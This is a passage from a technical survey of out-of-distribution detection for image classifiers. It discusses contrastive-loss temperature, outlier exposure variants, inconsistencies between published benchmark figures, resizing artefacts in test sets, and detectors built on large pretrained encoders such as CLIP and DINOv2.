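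Much of the apparent agreement on a temperature of 0.1 comes from copying. Ming and colleagues adopted it from SSD+, along with the learning rate and batch size. Sun and colleagues also used 0.1 for KNN+, according to *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023). PALM uses 0.1 for its main loss but 0.5 for the loss between prototypes. The higher value spreads the repulsion over more prototypes.

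The temperature tests for CIDER and PALM used outliers from the benchmark. PALM's 28.0% at 0.1 is also its headline result on the five test sets, so the ablation isn't independent evidence for a temperature of 0.1. That temperature was already standard, so choosing it may not have required the test outliers. But anyone applying these methods to new data would have to find a suitable temperature without seeing the eventual outliers, and neither ablation tests a way to do that.

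The two prototype methods from 2026 keep the same relation between temperature and concentration. Peng and colleagues reuse the baselines' settings for PID where possible. Their main sensitivity tests vary the thresholds and timing for adding and removing prototypes.

For APEX, Peng and colleagues test the number of prototypes and the strength of the score adjustment. APEX also has a separate temperature $\tau_q$ in its detection score, where it combines the quality ratings of a class's prototypes into one confidence value. If all $K$ prototypes of a class have quality $Q$, the confidence is

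$$Q + \tau_q \ln K$$

A class with six prototypes gets a higher confidence than a class with two that matches the image equally well, and a higher $\tau_q$ widens the difference. This temperature changes how readily the detector accepts images near each class, but it does not affect the embeddings.

### Temperature in a loss term for outliers

When training includes outliers, the temperature also determines which familiar classes repel them. In OPSupCon's outlier terms, each class or image repels an outlier in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its cosine with the outlier. For a street sign with cosine 0.7 to "clock", 0.3 to "cup" and 0.1 to "chair", the shares are:

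| Temperature | Clock | Cup | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 30% | 25% |

A low temperature suits a detector that scores images by their largest cosine with a prototype, because training then lowers that cosine directly. As the sign moves away from the clocks, other classes account for more of the push. At a temperature of 0.1, once the sign's cosine with "clock" has fallen to 0.35 and the other two cosines are unchanged, "clock" has 59% of the push and "cup" has 36%.

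At very high temperatures, the term depends almost entirely on the average cosine:

$$\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{s_c/\tau} \approx \log C + \frac{1}{\tau C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c$$

If the prototypes sum to zero, the outlier's cosines also sum to zero, and the last term vanishes wherever the outlier lies. The penalty is still lower at a perpendicular position, but only through a much weaker effect proportional to $1/\tau^2$. In the earlier example of three prototypes in a plane, moving an outlier from halfway between two prototypes to a position perpendicular to the plane lowers the penalty by 4.6 at a temperature of 0.1, but by only 0.2 at 1.0.

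If the term sums over individual images, the number of images also matters. Suppose the street sign has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one clock and 0.3 with each of a hundred other familiar images. The clock accounts for 35% of the push at a temperature of 0.1 but only 2% at 0.5. At a high temperature, many moderately similar images can together outweigh the one the sign most resembles.

In PASCL, a distant outlier is barely pushed away from the anchor at a temperature of 0.1. At 0.5, an outlier at cosine 0.1 still has 17% of the softmax weight when the anchor's positive is at 0.9. Training at a higher temperature therefore continues to move outliers that are already well separated.

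The total push on an outlier's cosines from each of OPSupCon's loss terms is always $1/\tau$, so lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 also makes the term five times as strong. An experiment on the temperature would need to adjust the term's weight to separate this effect from the temperature's effect on which classes repel the outlier. The ablations on CIDER and PALM can't separate the two effects, because neither method trains on outliers.

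### Softening predictions and outlier labels

ODIN uses "temperature" differently. It divides a trained network's logits by a temperature $T$ at test time, before the softmax, without changing the network. This never changes an image's top class, but it can change how images rank against one another.

Suppose one image has logits 10, 8 and 0, and another has 3, 0 and 0. At $T=1$, their top probabilities are 88% and 91%, so the second image looks more familiar. At $T=10$, they are 46% and 40%, and the order reverses. A high $T$ makes the score depend on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, while at $T=1$ the second-highest logit has much more influence.

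In the OpenOOD results that Lu and colleagues list, ODIN has a lower AUROC than plain MSP on CIFAR-10's near outliers (82.9% against 88.0%) but a higher one on CIFAR-100's far outliers (79.3% against 77.8%). ODIN also alters each test image slightly, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the temperature. Dividing by $T$ would not change the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour or prototype score, since dividing every cosine by the same positive number preserves their order.

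*AOE* (adaptive confidence outlier exposure; Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a temperature $T$ to soften the labels of auxiliary outliers during training. Ordinary outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on these outliers, even for a school bus, which resembles a truck far more than a cat. AOE replaces the equal probabilities with the network's own prediction, softened by dividing its logits by $T$.

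If the school bus has logits of 4 for "truck", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the network gives "truck" a probability of 94%. With $T=4$, the target is 54% for "truck", 26% for "dog" and 20% for "cat". As $T$ grows without limit, the target approaches a third for each class, as in ordinary outlier exposure. AOE learns $T$ by balancing two losses, one that pushes the targets to be nearly equal and one that keeps them close to the current prediction. It does not use the temperature at test time.

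This is almost the reverse of a low-temperature contrastive term, which would push the bus hardest away from "truck". Wan and colleagues argue that equal labels worsen an upper bound on the separation between familiar images and outliers. A better bound doesn't guarantee better separation, so the case for AOE depends on its results. AOE lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 0.64% for near outliers and 9.11% for far ones, compared with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, the reductions were between 2.0% and 2.5% for both kinds.

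## How far the reported benchmark gains can be trusted

AOE's gains over outlier exposure are mostly about 2%. Published scores for one and the same method often differ by much more than that between papers. These are average FPR95 figures:

| Method and training set | Ming and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Seifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, CIFAR-100 | 67.48 | 61.12 | 85.17 |
| KNN+, CIFAR-100 | 60.22 | 45.20 | – |
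| CIDER, CIFAR-100 | 46.89 | 52.08 | – |
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | – | 3.36 | 83.90 |

The ranking of methods also changes between columns. CIDER beats KNN+ by 13 points in the first column and loses to it by 7 in the second. In the last column, CSI and outlier exposure look nearly useless because their results are close to the 95% that a detector with random scores would get.

### Tracing the gaps on CIFAR-100

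Ming and colleagues trained CIDER with a ResNet-34 for 500 epochs. Wu and colleagues used a Wide ResNet and reran CIDER, but copied the CSI and KNN+ figures from the paper on DAL, another method that trains on outliers. Seifi and colleagues copied their figures from the first version of *OpenOOD*, which used a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs.

The choice of network can affect results more than the choice of method. When Wu and colleagues applied outlier exposure to CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 37.8% with a Wide ResNet, 57.0% with a ResNet-18 and 62.1% with a DenseNet.

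The first two columns average over outlier sets with the same five names, but the individual scores disagree widely. Each cell gives Ming and colleagues' FPR95 first and Wu and colleagues' second:

| Outliers for CIFAR-100 | CSI | KNN+ | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 44.5 / 64.5 | 39.2 / 32.5 | 23.1 / 16.5 |
| LSUN | 75.6 / 25.9 | 49.0 / 47.4 | 16.2 / 45.5 |
| iSUN | 76.6 / 70.6 | 75.0 / 39.8 | 71.7 / 66.0 |
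| Textures | 61.6 / 61.5 | 57.2 / 43.1 | 43.9 / 49.8 |
| Places365 | 79.1 / 83.1 | 80.7 / 63.3 | 79.6 / 82.7 |

CIDER's gap comes from LSUN. Without that set, its two averages are nearly equal, at 54.6% and 53.7%. For CSI, a 20-point difference on SVHN partly cancels a 50-point difference in the other direction on LSUN. The copied figures for KNN+ are better on all five sets, and iSUN accounts for nearly half of its gap.

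"LSUN" can mean two test sets, one with cropped images and one with resized images. Seifi and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with SupCon and prototypes. It accepted 21% of the cropped images and 70% of the resized ones as in-distribution. This gap could explain part of the disagreement on LSUN, and swapping one version for the other would move a five-set average by about ten points.

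Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with Places on ImageNet, where their rerun of DAL gave very different results from those in the DAL paper. They used a curated subset of Places with scenes such as hayfields and cornfields, which resemble ImageNet's "hay" and "corn" classes. They think the DAL paper sampled from the whole Places365 collection, where most scenes are easier to reject.

For CSI, by contrast, differences in the network and its training probably explain most of why the OpenOOD figure, 85.17%, is higher than those in the other papers. The OpenOOD average includes two near-OOD sets and handwritten digits, but these add only 3.5 points. On the three sets that all the papers share (SVHN, textures and Places365), CSI averages 61.7% in Ming and colleagues' table, 69.7% in Wu and colleagues' and 81.7% in the OpenOOD figures. Tack and colleagues trained CSI for 1,000 epochs, ten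 times as long as OpenOOD did.

Shorter training doesn't always have such a large overall effect. OPSupCon with texture outliers has an average FPR95 of 59.4% on OpenOOD's six sets after the full schedule and 61.9% after the short one. The averages are close because large changes on individual sets partly offset each other, with FPR95 rising from 44% to 80% on house numbers and falling from 34% to 10% on handwritten digits.

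AUROC is more stable. KNN+ gets 86.1% in one paper and 87.6% in the other, although its FPR95 differs by 15 points. CSI gets 84.8% and 85.1%. (Wu and colleagues' table gives CSI's average as 95.05%, but its five entries average 85.05%.)

### Outlier exposure at 3% and 84%

The two figures for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 are so far apart that most explanations fail:

- **Test sets.** On the three sets that both averages include, outlier exposure gets 4.6% in one case and 82.9% in the other.
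- **Network.** With a ResNet-18, Wu and colleagues still get 6.4%.
- **Training length.** The later OpenOOD also trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, yet near-OOD AUROC rose from about 76% in the first version to 94.8%.
- **Definition of FPR95.** AUROC doesn't depend on which class counts as positive, and it also differs, at 99.0% against 75.6%.

Reported gains can also depend on the auxiliary outliers and the remaining training settings. In the first OpenOOD, outlier exposure did worse than plain MSP, which had an FPR95 of 58.4%. The outliers used to train outlier exposure shared classes with the test outliers, which should have helped, so something else in the setup was probably unsuitable. Wu and colleagues found that the original settings for outlier exposure worked much worse than their own, so a careless rerun can easily produce a weak baseline.

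### Test images with resizing artefacts

Many older results use resized LSUN and ImageNet images that the team behind ODIN released. Tack and colleagues noticed that a faulty resizing procedure had left artificial noise in them. To measure how much this matters, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation (TV), and compares the result with the average over $M$ training images. With high meaning familiar, the score is

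$$S_{\text{smooth}}(x) = -\Big|\,\text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{TV}(x_m)\Big|$$

They also made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing function. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The last three columns use MSP on trained networks.

| Outliers | Pixel smoothness | Cross-entropy | SupCon | CSI with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty | 95.7 | 90.7 | 92.8 | 96.3 |
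| LSUN, fixed | 44.1 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet, faulty | 90.5 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 52.8 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 90.5 |

Counting pixel differences detects out-of-distribution images in the faulty sets better than the confidence of a trained cross-entropy classifier does. The artefacts also exaggerate the differences between methods. On the fixed sets, CSI's lead over SupCon shrinks from 3.5 to 0.5 points for LSUN and from 4.8 to 1.9 for ImageNet. The fixed sets also contain different photographs, so the artefacts may not account for the whole change.

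Pixel smoothness alone separates the house-number images in SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 86%. A high score on SVHN, which appears in nearly every comparison, is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises unfamiliar objects.

An artefact makes detection easy only if the network's features reflect it. The ResNet-50 that accepted 70% of the resized LSUN images as in-distribution evidently made little use of whatever distinguished them.

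### Outliers and settings that suit the test

Seifi and colleagues used textures for both training and testing. Less direct overlaps between training and test data are harder to avoid. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) reports that the current OpenOOD supplies Tiny597, a set of small ImageNet photographs, as the auxiliary outliers for both CIFAR datasets. One of the near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet. Its classes differ from those in Tiny597, but both sets come from ImageNet and look similar.

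*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) provides evidence that similarity between training outliers and test outliers matters. Training with Tiny597, a set of ImageNet photographs, improved detection on most of OpenOOD's outlier sets for CIFAR-10 but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like those photographs.

In another experiment, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third "unknown" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

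Choosing settings using the test outliers has a similar effect, a concern already discussed for PID's threshold and the weights in RankOOD's score. Li and colleagues measured how much a detector could gain from knowing the outliers. Using ImageNet networks, they computed principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, from familiar images and outliers together. They then kept the number of components that gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC.

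Choosing the components that best detected the test outliers raised AUROC by more than ten points on average over four networks, without retraining. But the components that best detected one outlier set made detection worse on two others. Most AUROC differences between training losses are smaller than ten points, so even mild tuning on the test outliers could produce an apparent improvement.

Some methods leave little room to improve the reported results through tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of weights for their two feature losses on CIFAR-10, and average FPR95 stayed between 2.2% and 2.7%. Their main reported result, 2.49%, is not the lowest of the 16.

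### Averages that hide failures

In Ming and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, CIDER's average AUROC is 12 points higher than MSP's, but its AUROC on Places365 is slightly lower, at 73.4% against 74.2%.

In the short-schedule comparison by Seifi and colleagues, the gains are spread more unevenly across test sets. On CIFAR-100, OPSupCon with texture outliers reduces average FPR95 to 61.9%, from 82.4% for MSP. Handwritten digits and textures account for 19.7 of those 20.5 points, and OPSupCon was trained on textures as outliers. Across the other four sets, the gain averages just over one point. On CIFAR-10 images, the nearest outliers in the comparison, OPSupCon does worse than MSP (87.2% against 81.8%).

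An average over far-OOD sets mostly measures whether a detector can reject house numbers, textures and scenes. Adding near-OOD sets to the same average helps only a little, because a single easy set can outweigh them. This is a good reason to report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, as OpenOOD does.

### Results under common rules

Zhang and colleagues evaluate methods with the same data and code, which removes many of the differences between papers' evaluations. In their tests, outlier exposure clearly helps detect near-OOD images on the two CIFAR datasets but adds little on ImageNet-200. Contrastive training on in-distribution images does less well, since CIDER and PALM both score below plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets.

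Even common rules can favor some methods over others. OpenOOD's standard schedule for CIFAR is 100 epochs, and Seifi and colleagues point out that supervised contrastive training usually needs more. A ranking under this schedule shows which method works best within 100 epochs, and it might change with longer training.

OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. The two ImageNet datasets also have "full-spectrum" leaderboards, which test whether a detector still accepts familiar classes when the images have changed, for example through blur. The standard leaderboards don't penalize a detector for rejecting these changed images.

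### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues raise a problem that better benchmarks would not fix. They argue that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes unknown ones. A feature-based detector tests whether an input's features are unusual, and MSP tests whether the prediction among known classes is uncertain, but neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

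In the simplest demonstration, a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks classified about 95% of test images from those classes correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

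Confidence scores can also fail when the features are good. Some ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so a network rightly assigns low confidence to any single label. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the in-distribution data, confidence scores separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

They also object to outlier exposure. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without Tiny597 as outliers, three times each, and measured accuracy on shifted images of the known classes. The shifted images came from two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and from CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and snow. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these datasets, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

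Part of this loss may depend on which outliers were used. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from ImageNet, as does Tiny597, so the network may have learned to be unsure about any picture in that style. This can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.0% after five gentle epochs of outlier exposure, compared with 76.2% for the standard network, but they didn't test shifted images.

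### How well the objection holds up

A network with three classes is an extreme case, since more classes require more distinctions. Contrastive training without labels also pushes a network to learn features that the classes don't require. Yet CSI, which trains this way, struggled to tell dogs from cats after training on cats alone. The objection therefore applies to contrastive methods too, but less strongly. Among them, it applies most directly to SupCon, whose loss rewards features that ignore differences within a class.

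Li and colleagues also tried to measure the error that no feature-based detector could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and outliers, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. This probably overstates the unavoidable error, because a nearest-neighbour score isn't linear and could in principle separate groups that no linear boundary can.

Their argument against density scores has wider consequences. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ is an outlier are proportional to

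$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}$$

In a one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a normal distribution around 0 and outliers follow one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of outlier density to familiar density at $x$ is then $e^{2x-2}$. An input at −3 is about twelve times rarer among familiar data than an input at 2, so a score based only on familiar density would flag it first. But the ratio is 0.0003 at −3 and 7.4 at 2, so only the input at 2 is likely to be an outlier.

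Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is difficult because estimating the numerator requires an assumption about what outliers look like. Methods that use auxiliary outliers, rotated images or mixed features all rely on such an assumption. They can work well when it is roughly right but can fail when it is wrong, as in the keyboard experiment.

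### Detectors built on large pretrained encoders

Starting from an encoder trained on far more data can also provide features that the known classes don't require. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn from images without labels. Le-Gia and Ahn note that classifiers pretrained on large datasets and then fine-tuned had overtaken self-supervised detectors on common benchmarks by 2023.

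Reported AUROCs can differ greatly between methods on the pair of datasets that is hardest for contrastive training. HyperAI, a website that collects published results, lists scores with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Joint contrastive and supervised training, the method of Winkens and colleagues, scores 78.3%. Vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 after large-scale pretraining score between 95.5% and 98.0%. CLIP scores 94.7%, but it was given words describing both datasets, so it had information about the outliers that an ordinary detector lacks.

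This comparison of methods is uneven because any large collection of photographs contains cats, dogs and trucks, so CIFAR-10's classes are new to the classifier but not to the encoder. Li and colleagues found direct signs of this effect when they tested 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from ImageNet-21K whose classes don't overlap with those in ImageNet-1K. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which had therefore seen the outlier classes, had much higher AUROCs than others with similar classification accuracy.

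On ImageNet, pretraining helps but leaves many errors. These are Li and colleagues' FPR95 figures for MSP:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 80.4 | 68.1 |
| Small vision transformer | 79.7 | 67.2 |
| Small vision transformer, DINO | 76.1 | 61.2 |
| Large vision transformer, CLIP | 68.6 | 54.3 |
| Giant vision transformer, DINOv2 | 56.2 | 48.0 |

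DINO training alone makes little difference, and the ResNet-50 gets slightly worse. The clear gains come with the larger networks and datasets of CLIP and DINOv2. Replacing the MSP score with the largest logit also helps, lowering the DINOv2 network's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD from 56.2% to 44.8%.

Li and colleagues didn't test contrastive fine-tuning of these encoders, but their analysis suggests how it could affect them. Their linear classifier left more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD even with the giant DINOv2 network. Fine-tuning on the known classes provides no examples for learning the distinctions the encoder lacks, and making those classes compact might remove some distinctions it already has.

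Most of the error came from irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance between an input and the familiar images. Contrastive fine-tuning could reduce that noise by shrinking directions that don't help separate the known classes. But the useful directions differ between outlier sets, so fine-tuning could just as easily shrink the ones a detector needs. A fair test would compare a frozen encoder with the same encoder after cross-entropy and contrastive fine-tuning, using outlier classes that were absent from its pretraining data.
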